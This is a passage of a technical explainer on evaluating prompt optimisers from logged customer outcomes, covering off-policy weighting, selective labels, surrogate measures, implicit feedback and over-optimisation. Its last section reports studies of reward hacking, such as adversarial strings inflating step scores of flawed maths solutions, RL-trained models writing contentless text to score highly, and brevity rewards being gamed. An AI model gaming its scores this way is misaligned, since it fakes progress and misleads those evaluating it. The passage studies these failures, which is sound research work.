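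The weights are even less stable for tasks with many steps, because the weight for a whole task is the product of the ratios at each step. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of ten recorded steps, the weight is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) avoids weights by training a model of the environment on the log and simulating the new agent inside it. This also works when the old policy is unknown, but any errors in the simulated environment carry over into the estimate.

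### Weighting by similar sentences

An optimiser may have to compare a thousand prompts instead of two. If the old system picked among them evenly, each has a propensity of 0.001, and a log of 50,000 decisions contains only about 50 for each prompt. But many of those prompts produce nearly the same text, and the customer reacts to the text without seeing the prompt.

Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, use this to make the weights smaller. In their setting, a policy picks a prompt from a fixed list for each user, a language model writes a sentence, and the log records whether the user clicked. Their method, DSO, weights each outcome by

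π(sentences like s | x)/π₀(sentences like s | x)

where s is the sentence the user saw. Suppose the shop has 1,000 prompts for writing refusal emails and used prompt 17 once in 1,000 times, while a new policy would use it one time in ten. Ordinary weighting multiplies the outcome by 100. But if 60 of the prompts write nearly the same email, the old system sent an email like this 6% of the time. If the new policy would send one 12% of the time, the weight is only 2.

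To decide which sentences are alike, DSO turns each one into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then estimates how often the old system wrote sentences similar to s, giving closer matches more weight. Finally, it adjusts the new policy to favour prompts likely to produce sentences like those that earned clicks. One recorded click can therefore provide evidence about many prompts that the system did not use that time.

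A wide neighbourhood keeps the weights small, but it treats sentences as equally good when users might react to them differently. Kiyohara and colleagues prove that this difference in reactions is the main source of bias in their method. It could matter a great deal for refunds, because "this fault is covered" and "this fault is not covered" differ by one word and might have similar embeddings.

Kiyohara and colleagues first tested DSO on artificial data with up to 1,000 prompts. With 1,000 prompts, DSO did better using 500 records than its four competitors did using 8,000. The competitors included weighting, the direct method and a doubly robust version. The test favoured DSO somewhat, because in the artificial data different prompts could produce similar sentences, and similar sentences earned similar rewards.

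In the second test, Mistral 7B, a small open language model, wrote film descriptions using 1,000 candidate prompts taken from a website of related words. The log held 50,000 decisions. On average, DSO improved on descriptions written without a prompt five times as much as the other methods did. A second model, trained on ratings from the film site MovieLens, supplied the rewards and no person read the descriptions, so the test shows that DSO can learn from a log but not that viewers would like the results.

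DSO also needs the list of prompts and the old system's probability of choosing each one. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) introduces PolicyLift, a method that works without this information, and compares it with a version of DSO on the same film task. Such a method would suit a shop that kept its emails and their outcomes but not the prompts used to write them.

### Learning to predict which prompt will work

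A team that has tested several prompts on labelled questions can use the results to predict how well prompts will work on new questions. Sun, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2023) do this with Prompt-OIRL, described in *Query-Dependent Prompt Evaluation and Optimization with Offline Inverse RL*. They took six published prompts, such as "Let's think step by step", and recorded whether each one led a language model to the right answer on arithmetic problems. They then trained a small model to predict success from embeddings of the question and the prompt. This model can score a new prompt on a new question without running the language model or knowing the answer.

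This is the direct method with better data. Every prompt was tried on the same questions, so none could score higher because its questions were easier. Labels are still needed, but only for training. The table compares the accuracy of the predictions for GPT-3.5 on new questions with GPT-3.5's accuracy when asked to check its own answers.

| Problem set | Self-check, known prompts | Prompt-OIRL, known prompts | Self-check, new prompts | Prompt-OIRL, new prompts |
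|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAWPS | 66% | 96% | 66% | 80% |
| SVAMP | 80% | 96% | 80% | 86% |
| GSM8K | 66% | 66% | 65% | 65% |

Predictions were much better than self-checks on the two simpler sets, though the advantage was smaller for new prompts. They were no better on GSM8K, whose problems take more steps. The share of correct predictions on GSM8K was almost the same as the share of "right" predictions that came true, as happens when a model predicts "right" nearly every time. With Llama 2 7B on GSM8K, predictions for known prompts were correct 73% of the time, but always predicting failure would probably have scored about 80%, because the model seems to have solved only about a fifth of the problems.

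Choosing a prompt for each question with these predictions raised success by 8.8% over using the best single prompt for every question. Adding new prompts to the choices raised success by only 1.8% over choosing from the known ones. With 110 prompts to choose from, the method cost about $0.0006 per question, compared with $0.10 to have GPT-3.5 answer with every prompt and check the results.

*Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models* (February 2026), which warned about prompts tried mainly on easy queries, proposes a different prediction method, CPO. It uses *double machine learning*, which first removes whatever the request alone can predict and then estimates the effect of the prompt.

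1. Predict success from the request alone. Across both prompts, 86% of easy requests and 49% of hard ones succeeded.
2. Predict the prompt from the request alone. The chance of A was 20% for easy requests and 80% for hard ones.
3. Subtract both predictions. On easy requests with A, success was 4 points higher than predicted (90 − 86), and the use of A was 0.8 higher (1 − 0.2).
4. Divide one remainder by the other. The result, 4/0.8, is 5 points, A's true advantage. Hard requests with A give 1/0.2, also 5 points.

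CPO does this with embeddings in place of the two prompts and two types of request, so it can estimate the effect of an untried prompt. Its training data for mathematics came from running 201 prompts on each of 185 problems and scoring all 37,185 answers against known solutions. The experimenters then measured how well the estimates ranked unseen prompts and queries, on a scale where 0 means no relation to the true order and 1 means perfect agreement. CPO scored 0.061, against 0.044 for an ordinary prediction model. The scores were 0.128 against 0.098 for drawing charts, and 0.151 against 0.135 for analysing data. High scores are hard to reach because the true results were often simply right or wrong, but these rankings are still weak.

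CPO's prompts did slightly better than the alternatives. CPO solved 90.0% of 300 new mathematics problems, and APE, an early optimiser that tests many candidate instructions, solved 89.3%, a difference of two problems. CPO beat the next best method by 1.5 points on charts and 3 points on data analysis.

CPO was designed to correct for some prompts receiving more of the easy queries, but these experiments do not test that, because every prompt ran on every query. The gains may instead come from removing variation in difficulty. A real log would be a harder test. With fewer than about 29,000 scored answers, CPO ranked mathematics prompts less accurately than the ordinary model. On the chart task, its results also got worse when it described prompts and queries in too much detail. The paper attributes this to a lack of overlap, since finer descriptions leave fewer comparable cases.

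### Reusing people's rankings

Sometimes a person's feedback covers several alternatives at once, as when the experienced employee ranks three draft emails from best to worst. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) uses such rankings to estimate how often another model's first choice would match a person's favourite.

Ordinary weighting compares how likely each model was to produce the three drafts in the order shown. But if the employee's preference does not depend on the order, only the set of drafts matters. The new method, SetIPS, therefore takes the ratio of the models' probabilities of producing that set and multiplies it by the new model's probability of choosing the favourite from it. If there are only seven possible replies and the employee ranks them all, the replies can appear in 5,040 orders but form only one set, so the ratio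 is exactly 1 and the weights add no noise.

Bhargava and colleagues tested the estimates on 500 prompts from the Nectar dataset, which has seven ready-made replies to each prompt. They used Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, as the old policy and created new policies by mixing in increasing amounts of Meta's Llama 3. SetIPS was the most accurate when each ranking covered more than two replies, and ordinary weighting was always the least accurate. In separate tests on artificial data, the direct method was among the best when its model of preferences was correct, but did worse than weighting when the model was badly wrong.

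The method would help the refund shop choose between replies that staff had already ranked. It requires each model's probability of producing each reply, which many commercial services do not reveal. The seven candidate replies were fixed in advance, so the test does not show how well the method would work if a new model wrote an eighth.

### Paying for information

A shop that always uses prompt B will have no outcomes for prompt A, even after a million requests. To learn about A from customers' reactions, it has to use A with some customers. In statistics, this is a *contextual bandit* problem. For each request, the system receives a description of the situation, picks an action and records the outcome of that action alone. It has to balance using the action that looks best now against *exploration*, trying other actions to find out how good they are.

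The simplest form of exploration sends a fixed share of requests, chosen at random, to the other prompt. The table shows the trade-off over 10,000 requests, assuming success rates near 70%. The last column is the smallest gap the shop would detect four times in five.

| Share given to the trial prompt | Requests it handles | Extra failures if it is 10 points worse | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
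| 1% | 100 | 10 | 13 points |
| 5% | 500 | 50 | 5.9 points |
| 20% | 2,000 | 200 | 3.2 points |
| 50% | 5,000 | 500 | 2.6 points |

The first few hundred trials are the most informative. Raising the share from 1% to 5% causes up to 40 more failures and more than halves the detectable gap, while raising it from 20% to 50% causes up to 300 more and hardly changes the gap. Random assignment also means the shop knows the propensities, so it can use the same log to evaluate any rule that chooses between the two prompts, such as using A only for faulty goods, although each trial assigned with 5% probability has a weight of 20.

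A fixed share wastes trials on a prompt that is clearly failing. *Thompson sampling* avoids this with random draws like those of the Prompt Duel Optimizer. It draws a plausible success rate for each option and uses the option with the highest rate. An option's chance of being used, its propensity, changes with every new result, so the shop has to save the current propensity with each decision.

FABLE, a system Jin and colleagues built to adapt an assistant to its user, explores in this way. In their main test, it chose among 18 combinations of behaviour, each adding a fixed passage to the prompt. Before each draw, it removes any combination that the organisation's rules forbid. Penalising forbidden combinations heavily would be less safe, because an optimistic draw could outweigh the penalty. Similarly, the shop should never pay an obviously fraudulent claim as an experiment.

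Jin and colleagues prove that, if rewards follow a linear model, FABLE's total loss compared with always making the best permitted choice grows roughly with the square root of the number of requests, so the average loss per request keeps falling. Each run of their experiment had only 20 tasks, which left little time for exploration to improve later choices. Learning from feedback improved the match with users' preferred reply length by only 0.024, compared with 0.163 from telling the system about the user's preferences at the start.

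### When every prompt is new

A prompt that an optimiser has just written has a propensity of zero in every past record, so the records can't be weighted by prompt. The new prompt may still lead to actions that appear in those records. The shop can run it several times on old requests, at no risk to customers, and count how often it leads to a payment, a refusal or a referral to staff.

The old prompt refused requests like the one about the coat 90% of the time and paid them 10% of the time. If the new prompt pays them 80% of the time and refuses them 20%, each recorded payment gets a weight of 0.8/0.1 = 8 and each recorded refusal a weight of 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22. These weights give a fair estimate only if customers react to the action and not to the wording of the reply. Comparing similar sentences, as DSO does, accounts for wording, but it requires the old system to have sometimes written something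 close to the new text.

Neither approach helps if the old prompt refused every request about faulty goods, because the log then contains no payments on those requests for the shop to weight. The shop therefore couldn't evaluate the correction the refund prompt most needed this way, though it might easily evaluate a minor change in how the assistant handles unclear cases. A prediction model could score the correction, but only by extrapolating from other kinds of request.

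When the shop compares many new prompts, the highest score is likely to belong to one whose estimate depends on a few heavily weighted records, because those estimates are the noisiest. When Bhargava and colleagues optimise a policy with their estimates, they subtract a penalty that grows with its distance from the old policy. This keeps the search close to behaviour the log covers, but it also discourages the larger changes that might help most. To evaluate those changes, the shop has to collect new outcomes, for example by trying the new prompt on a small random share of requests in which either action would be acceptable.

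## When outcomes mislead

Collecting new outcomes takes time and sometimes means paying claims that the shop should have refused, so it matters how far an optimiser can rely on those outcomes. An outcome is good evidence about a decision only if the shop would have seen it whatever the decision, sees it in time, can attribute it to the decision, and wants what the outcome measures. Any of these conditions can fail even when every entry in the log is true. The usual argument for outcomes, that they are facts while a judge's verdict is only an opinion, is therefore not enough to show that they are good evidence.

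### Refused claims leave no outcome

Suppose 1,000 customers ask for refunds, and 100 of the claims are bad, meaning the shop's terms don't cover them. Customers send in their goods only after the shop approves a claim, so the technician never inspects goods from rejected claims. The table shows how two prompts would handle the same claims.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Does the shop find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
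| Claims approved | 900 | 500 | Yes |
| Bad claims approved | 60 (6.7% of approvals) | 20 (4.0% of approvals) | Yes, after inspection |
| Good claims refused | 60 | 420 | No |
| Bad claims refused | 40 | 80 | No |
| Right decisions | 880 | 560 | No |

Prompt B scores better because a smaller share of its approvals are bad, but it refuses 420 customers who are owed a refund, while A refuses 60. An optimiser that pushed this score further would produce a prompt that approves one obviously valid claim and refuses the other 999.

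Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named the problem in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Their example was bail, where a court can't learn whether a defendant would fail to return unless the judge releases him. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) adds lending and hiring as examples; an employer sees job performance only for the people it hires. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which testing lending algorithms on approved applicants gave a wrong estimate of their accuracy for all applicants.

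Selective labels also make generous prompts harder to test than strict ones. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that made small loans. If a new system was stricter than the loan officers, the repayment records covered every loan it would have refused, but if it was more generous, the extra loans had no records. The same problem arises if B approves only claims that A also approves. If A has been running, the shop has an outcome for every claim B would approve. If B has been running, 400 of A's approvals have no outcome, and A could pay anywhere from 20 to 420 bad claims.

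### Recovering the missing outcomes

D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues that allows a fair comparison without extra outcomes if both policies are in use and cases go to them at random. Suppose the shop sends 1,000 random claims to each prompt. Both groups should contain about the same number of bad claims, though nobody knows that number. Since A pays 60 bad claims and B pays 20, B must have refused 40 more. B refused 400 more claims in total, so the other 360 were good. Switching from A to B would therefore make sense only if paying a bad claim did more than nine times as much harm as refusing a good one.

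This comparison doesn't show how many good claims either prompt refuses. To find out, the shop could approve a random 50 of the 500 claims B refused. About 42 would be good and 8 bad, so at the cost of 8 bad payments the shop could estimate that roughly 84% of B's refusals were wrong, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. It could instead offer free inspections to 50 refused customers, but some wouldn't send in their goods, and their claims might differ from the rest. A court or a hospital may be unable to run either experiment.

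Experts can judge some cases that have no outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions of neurological recovery. It scores a model against real outcomes where they exist, and otherwise against experts' guesses about what would have happened. The shop's experienced employee could do the same for a sample of refusals, but that would mean collecting labels again. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose using cases on which experts consistently agree. They argue that standard corrections for selection often fail even when the records contain everything relevant. But agreement between experts is weak evidence if they all follow the same faulty rule.

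Differences between experts can also help. If a shop assigns claims to employees at random and one employee approves far more than her colleagues, her cases show how the claims they refuse tend to turn out. Without random assignment, unrecorded influences on the staff's decisions cause the same problem as they do for weighting. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the data may then establish only a range for a policy's quality.

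### Failures that have not happened yet

Approved claims can also mislead if the shop checks them too early. Suppose customers eventually reopen 10% of cases, at an even rate over the 30 days after closing. The shop installs a new prompt and checks it after ten days, when its cases are five days old on average. Only a sixth of the reopenings have happened, so a prompt no better than the old one will show a reopening rate of 1.7%. Even a prompt with a true rate of 18% will show only 3%. An optimiser that counts every case still closed as a success will therefore rank the newest prompt highest.

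The shop can avoid this by counting only cases that are at least 30 days old, but each round of optimisation then takes more than a month. Some published methods, such as DRPG from Chang and colleagues, need a verdict on each answer before the next question arrives. At 100 requests a day, the shop would make about 3,000 decisions before it knew the full outcome of the first.

A quicker solution is to compare each prompt's cases at the same age, for example by the share that customers reopen within five days. This works if the new prompt doesn't affect when people complain. A reply that asks the customer to wait a week for a review would lower the five-day rate without solving the problem.

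### Early signs in place of late results

Some outcomes take too long to wait for. If the shop wants customers to buy again within a year, it can't wait a year to judge each prompt. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), on industry practice, describes the simplest substitute, which is using the short-term effect on a measure, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor, to estimate the long-term effect. In 2019, Athey and colleagues proposed a more careful method, the *surrogate index*, which can combine many early signs.

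1. Using old cases whose late outcome is known, fit a model that predicts this outcome from the early signs and the situation.
2. Assign new requests to the prompts at random and record the early signs.
3. Use the model to predict the late outcome of each new case, and compare the average prediction for each prompt.

The main condition for this to work comes from medical statistics. According to *Informed decision‐making*, Prentice required in 1989 that an early substitute, or *surrogate*, capture all of the treatment's influence on the true outcome. In the shop's terms,

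P(Y | S, X, A) = P(Y | S, X)

where Y is the late outcome, S the early signs, X the situation and A the prompt. Once the shop knows the early signs and the situation, learning which prompt handled the request must not change its prediction. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists two further assumptions. The choice of prompt in the new experiment must be as good as random, and the early signs must predict the late outcome in the same way in the old data and the new. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) points out that these data may in fact vary greatly.

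Suppose the early sign is whether a customer reopens her case within a week. Under the old prompt 20% of customers do, and 20% of those buy again within a year, compared with 50% of the others. A new prompt adds the sentence "This decision is final", and only 5% reopen their cases. The surrogate index predicts that the share of customers who buy again will rise from 44% to

0.95 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 48.5%

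But suppose that as many customers are dissatisfied as before, and most of them have simply given up complaining. The cold wording also puts off some of the satisfied customers, so that only 45% of them buy again. The true figure is then

0.80 × 0.45 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 40%

The index predicted a gain of 4.5 points, but the shop lost 4 points. The condition failed because the relationship between the early sign and later purchases changed. Among customers who did not reopen their cases, 50% bought again under the old prompt but only 41% under the new one.

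Statisticians call this reversal the *surrogate paradox*. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives a medical example. Patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die of heart disease, so regulators approved a drug that reduced these heartbeats. Later trials found that the drug significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes two ways the condition can fail. First, a treatment can affect the late outcome by a route that the early signs don't capture, as the cold wording did. Recording more early signs makes this less likely. Second, a hidden cause can affect both the early sign and the late outcome. For instance, loyal customers may complain less and buy more whatever the assistant does, so old data would exaggerate the benefit of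 preventing a complaint. Recording more early signs doesn't necessarily fix this. The shop can still check the index by following some customers for the full year and seeing whether the index ranked past prompts correctly. Such checks matter more with an optimiser, because it may produce prompts unlike any in the old data.

### Which decision caused the outcome

Assigning credit to individual steps gets harder as a task gets longer, even when outcomes are complete and timely. Suppose a claim takes five steps, the assistant gets each one right 95% of the time, and any mistake spoils the result. The assistant will fail on about 23% of claims, but nearly four in five of the steps in those failures will be correct. With 20 steps at the same accuracy, 64% of attempts will fail, and 92% of the steps in those failures will be correct. An optimiser that penalises every step before a bad outcome will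 mostly penalise correct ones.

With many records, an optimiser can detect that failure follows mistakes more often than it follows correct steps. But in the 20-step task, failure also follows 62% of correct steps, so a step has to vary across many tasks before its effect is clear. FABLE and MSCE need fewer records because they rely on assumptions about how choices combine or on a model's comments about its own work. The shop could avoid relying on either by varying one step at random, for example by asking half of its customers how the fault arose before deciding. The difference in outcomes between the two halves would measure the question's effect, though each trial tests only one step.

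Outcomes also depend on luck. If nine claims in ten are genuine when the photo shows a broken zip with no sign of force, paying is the right decision, even though one payment in ten will be a mistake. An optimiser that writes a lesson after every bad outcome may add a rule against paying such claims. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) makes the general point that a good outcome is not the same as a good decision, because the result depends partly on events outside the decision-maker's control. Luck has less effect on averages over many similar cases than on lessons from single cases.

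A new season can change the mix of requests, as the bad batch of zips did, and the remedy is again to compare prompts on randomly assigned requests from the same period. A measure learned from past reactions can also go out of date. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tuned chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One model learned to predict which of two replies trained reviewers would prefer. Its accuracy was 72.5% on the September 2024 batch of recorded conversations, the latest in its training data, but only 56% to 58% on the next three batches, up to late December, where guessing would give 50%. For live conversations, accuracy fell from 61% to between 50% and 51%.

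Training on the latest batch restored accuracy, so unpredictable preferences alone do not explain the drop. Meta was also changing its chat models during this period, which may explain part of it.

### Decisions that change who asks

Sometimes the decisions themselves cause the change. Researchers call this *performative prediction* when a model's predictions alter what it is trying to predict, and the same can happen with refunds. In the formula for true quality, the requests to come then depend on the policy:

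J(π) = E[q(x, a)], with x drawn from D(π)

where D(π) is the mix of requests that customers send once π has been in use for some time. Old records contain the mix that an earlier policy produced.

Suppose a prompt tells a model to pay every claim for a broken zip without asking for a photo. In the first month, 50 of 1,000 claims are bad, so 95% of the decisions are right. Word then spreads, and 250 more bad claims arrive each month. Now only 950 of 1,250 decisions are right, or 76%, although the prompt has not changed.

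A strict policy can produce evidence that appears to support it. Prompt B refuses 420 of 900 good claims. If half of the honest customers stop making claims, everyone else continues, and B approves the same proportions of good and bad claims as before, it will approve 240 good claims and 20 bad ones. The share of bad claims among its approvals rises from 4.0% to 7.7%, which may lead an optimiser to make the prompt stricter still. After several rounds, it could settle on a prompt that suits the remaining customers but would have been a poor choice for the original ones.

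Randomly assigning requests to two prompts won't reveal this, because both prompts serve the same customers, who respond to the shop's overall reputation. As D'Amour notes, the methods for selective labels also assume that a decision about one case does not affect the outcome of another. The shop could use different prompts in different regions for several months, but with ten regions it would have ten units to compare instead of thousands of requests.

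### Silence is not satisfaction

Most customers give no feedback, and the shop has to decide what their silence means. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe positive reactions, such as copying a chatbot's answer, with a simple formula:

observed reaction = satisfaction × willingness to react

Each term is 1 or 0, so a reaction appears only if the user is satisfied and acts on it. Suppose 80% of customers are satisfied with a reply and 10% of satisfied customers press a "helpful" button. Out of 1,000 customers, 80 press it and 920 do not, but 720 of those 920 (78%) are satisfied. Counting silence as failure would give the reply a score of 8%.

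This error can change the ranking of replies when satisfied customers stay silent more often after some replies than others. Suppose 20% of satisfied customers press the button after a short message, but only 5% do after a long explanation. A short message that satisfies 80% of customers will score 16%, while an explanation that satisfies 90% will score 4.5%. An optimiser would keep the short message, even though the explanation satisfied more customers.

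Wang and colleagues propose ImplicitRM, which estimates satisfaction and willingness to react from the text of the request and reply, then uses the two estimates to calculate the probability that each silent user is satisfied. They prove that this removes the bias if these probabilities are correct. However, users' actions reveal only the product of satisfaction and willingness to react. A reaction rate of 8% could mean that 80% of users are satisfied and 10% of those react, or that 10% are satisfied and 80% of those react, so separating the two requires further assumptions or data. The experiments simulated silent users by hiding ratings in existing datasets, so they don't show how well the method works with real users.

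Some systems treat silence as approval instead. In *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), a program scores the user's next message. Words such as "thanks" and "continue" raise the score, while "incorrect" and "redo" lower it. Carrying on without correcting the assistant also counts as a favourable sign. This could work for someone revising a document line by line, who would probably object to a bad change. But in the refund shop, a customer who stops arguing may have decided that the dispute isn't worth her time.

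When few people respond, each response has more influence, including any fake ones. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* that prompt optimisers were substantially more vulnerable to manipulated feedback than to manipulated queries alone.

### What users' words are worth

Written reactions contain more information than a button click, but researchers disagree about how useful they are for learning. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two public collections of chatbot conversations. Complaints and corrections were common later in conversations, while praise was rare and sometimes misleading. In one collection, requests that drew praise were of lower quality than randomly chosen ones, partly because some users praised the model to encourage it to do harmful things. A system that learns from praise may also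 learn to please its users instead of helping them. Training on replies revised using the content of users' complaints improved results on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, respond that the feedback is useful but standard evaluations miss its benefits. Across 1,000 real examples, giving models the user's feedback when they revised a flawed reply raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a larger model and from 26% to 53% for a smaller one. When only the version written with feedback fixed the problem, a judge comparing it with the other version preferred it only 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. A shop that uses a judge to check improvements based on customers' complaints may therefore reject good ones.

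The figures for real conversations are uncertain because another model judged whether each problem had been fixed, and its verdicts agreed only weakly with a person's. Agreement was strong on a second set, where the researchers had deliberately damaged good replies and so knew what was wrong. On that set, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 86% to 96% for the larger model and from 43% to 78% for the smaller.

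These results do not necessarily contradict those of Liu and colleagues. A complaint can help a model fix the reply that caused it without improving the replies that other people receive. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to select feedback that should apply to everyone who asked the same question, and the model kept only 47.9% of the feedback. Much of the rest was personal, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and later explains that it should be vegan. A prompt optimiser that turned such comments into standing instructions would make the assistant worse for other users.

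Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested what happens when a system learns from reactions for weeks. A small language model attempted 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop, and each night training adjusted some added weights so that it would imitate the attempts that appeared to have gone well. When these attempts were selected by their true outcomes, the model's score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. In another test, a separate model selected them by reading the reactions of simulated customers, some of whom were polite even when the assistant failed. In three of the five runs, the score fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night. The training data in each of these runs included between one and three failed attempts after which the customer had warmly thanked the assistant for trying and left.

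An improved reader first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result. Four of five runs then scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, but clear verdicts were so rare that the model learned from only about two attempts a day. By day 60, those four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at least 90% of the attempts the model learned from had succeeded. Kongsilp could not explain the decline. The task was also narrow, since the model mostly learned or forgot how to complete a purchase at all.

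Reading customers' reactions correctly was not enough in a second simulation, where the assistant changed bookings and orders in a database the customers could not see. Many sincerely thanked the assistant after it had failed, and 80% of the conversations that the reader accepted were failures. Over 30 days of learning from accepted conversations, the larger of two small models went from completing 23% of test tasks to 4%. It still fell to 13% when it learned only from true successes, about three-quarters of which came from airline tasks. There were only three runs of each kind and none without learning, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

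Kongsilp recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result. A customer seeking a refund can see whether the money has arrived, but she may not know what the shop's terms allow. If the assistant wrongly tells her that faulty goods can be refunded only within 30 days, she may believe it, thank it and leave, and the log will show a polite exchange and a closed case.

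## Why a rising score can hide worse work

If an optimiser counts a closed case as a success even though the assistant misinformed the customer, it will keep the prompt that produced the error. One such error does little harm, but optimisation can turn an occasional mistake into the assistant's usual behaviour.

### Hacking, luck and harmless error

*Over-optimisation* means pushing a proxy past the point where true quality stops rising with it. The clearest sign, in Wahi's account, is a step from one policy to the next in which the score rises and the work gets worse:

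Ĵ(π₂) > Ĵ(π₁) but J(π₂) < J(π₁)

*Reward hacking* means raising the score by exploiting an error in the measure, without doing the task better. True quality may fall, but it may also stay the same, as it did with a prompt in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) that copied vocabulary the judge rated highly.

A score can also be wrong without any hacking. The table shows four changes to the refund prompt, with all figures in per cent.

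| What happened | Score, old prompt | Score, new prompt | New prompt's score on fresh requests | True quality, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant error | 80 | 85 | 85 | 70, then 75 |
| Luck | 70 | 85 | 70 | 70, then 70 |
| Reward hacking without a decline | 72 | 80 | 80 | 70, then 70 |
| Over-optimisation | 80 | 86 | 86 | 75, then 68 |

A judge that rates every prompt 10 points too high still ranks them all correctly, so an optimiser can safely use it. A score gain that came from luck disappears when the same judge scores new requests. If the gain came from exploiting a mistake the judge makes, it remains, because the judge makes the same mistake on the new requests. Detecting it requires a different source of evidence.

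The important quantity is therefore the change in error during optimisation. Wahi defines the gap g(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π) and suggests reporting g(π) − g(π₀), the error added since the starting policy π₀. In the table, this difference is zero for the constant error and 13 points for the over-optimised prompt.

Some researchers reserve the term "hacking" for optimisation that leaves the policy worse than it was at the start. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a measure that correlates with true reward under the starting policy, π₀. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes the condition for hacking as J(π*) < J(π₀), where J is true reward and π* is the policy that scores highest on the measure. Suppose optimisation takes the refund assistant from 60% to 80% and then back to 70%. The shop has over-optimised, but this isn't hacking by that definition,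 because the assistant is still better than it was at the start.

### Three premises, and how each can fail

The argument that optimisation leads to hacking has three premises: the measure overrates some outputs, the optimiser can reach them, and it keeps them because they score well. If any premise is false, the conclusion does not follow.

The usual argument for the first premise is that a score has to leave things out. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluation as compression, in which a rich goal becomes one number and very different outputs can receive the same mark. A checker that reads only the last line of a proof may give full marks to both a sound proof and an invented one. But Wahi points out that a single number can preserve all the ordering that a particular task requires. If the task is to write an email without commas,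 a program that checks only for commas measures everything that matters, even though it ignores nearly everything else about the email.

Whether an optimiser can reach the overrated outputs depends on how it searches. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested models that score each step of a mathematical solution. They searched for strings of text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On Skywork 1.5B, a small scoring model, a string of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95. On Qwen 7B, the same kind of search lowered the average from 0.66 to 0.44. Tiwari and colleagues think Qwen resisted the search because it gives each solution the score of its weakest step.

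The protection did not extend to other searches. A model trained with reinforcement learning against Qwen's scores learned to write text with too little content to be wrong. Across the training experiments, models reached scores above 0.9 while solving fewer than 4% of the competition problems. The trained model was small and would probably have solved few of these problems anyway, so this is evidence that scores can rise without an improvement in ability, not that training reduced ability. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also finds that language models judging mathematics without worked examples are easy to exploit with reinforcement learning.

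The third premise fails if good work scores even higher and is just as easy to find. It also fails if the measure errs only by underrating good work, because there are then no overrated bad outputs for the optimiser to select, though it may miss some good ones.

A score can favour worse work even when every part of it is sound, because some points are easier to earn than others. Suppose the shop wants replies that are both correct and short, so it gives one point for the right action and one for a reply under 40 words. A curt refusal is always short and happens to be right on 40% of requests, so it averages 1.40 points. A careful reply is right on 85% of requests but short on only 40%, so it averages 1.25. The optimiser will choose the curt refusal.

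In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) prove that, in a simplified model, reinforcement learning leads to this outcome whenever the secondary reward is easier to earn and the two rewards count equally. In their experiments, a language model trained for both correctness and brevity solved 22% of mathematics problems within four attempts, compared with 58% when brevity earned credit only in correct answers. One model trained on the simple sum of the two rewards was asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21 and answered only "1". The correct answer is 4, which takes more than one line of working to find.

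### When a measure is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

Ĵ(π) < Ĵ(π′) but J(π) > J(π′)

A rising score can hide worse work when one available policy scores higher than another but does worse work. If no such pair of policies exists, an optimiser can raise the score as far as possible without making the work worse.

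They illustrate this with a robot that cleans three rooms, but the same point holds for late, faulty and unclear refund requests, if each kind is equally common. Suppose a prompt handles each kind either always correctly or always wrongly, and its true quality is the number of kinds it gets right. If the shop checks only the late and faulty requests, the score is unhackable, because a change that raises it can lose at most the unclear kind and so can't lower true quality. If the shop checks only the late requests, a prompt that gets just those right scores 1, while one that gets the faulty and unclear requests right scores 0, despite handling twice as many kinds correctly.

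Checking only two of the three kinds of request is no longer safe once a prompt can be right some of the time. If unclear requests go unchecked, a prompt that is right on 60% of late requests, 60% of faulty ones and no unclear ones scores 1.2, which is also its true quality. A prompt that is right on 60% of late requests, 50% of faulty ones and all unclear ones scores only 1.1, although its true quality is 2.1.

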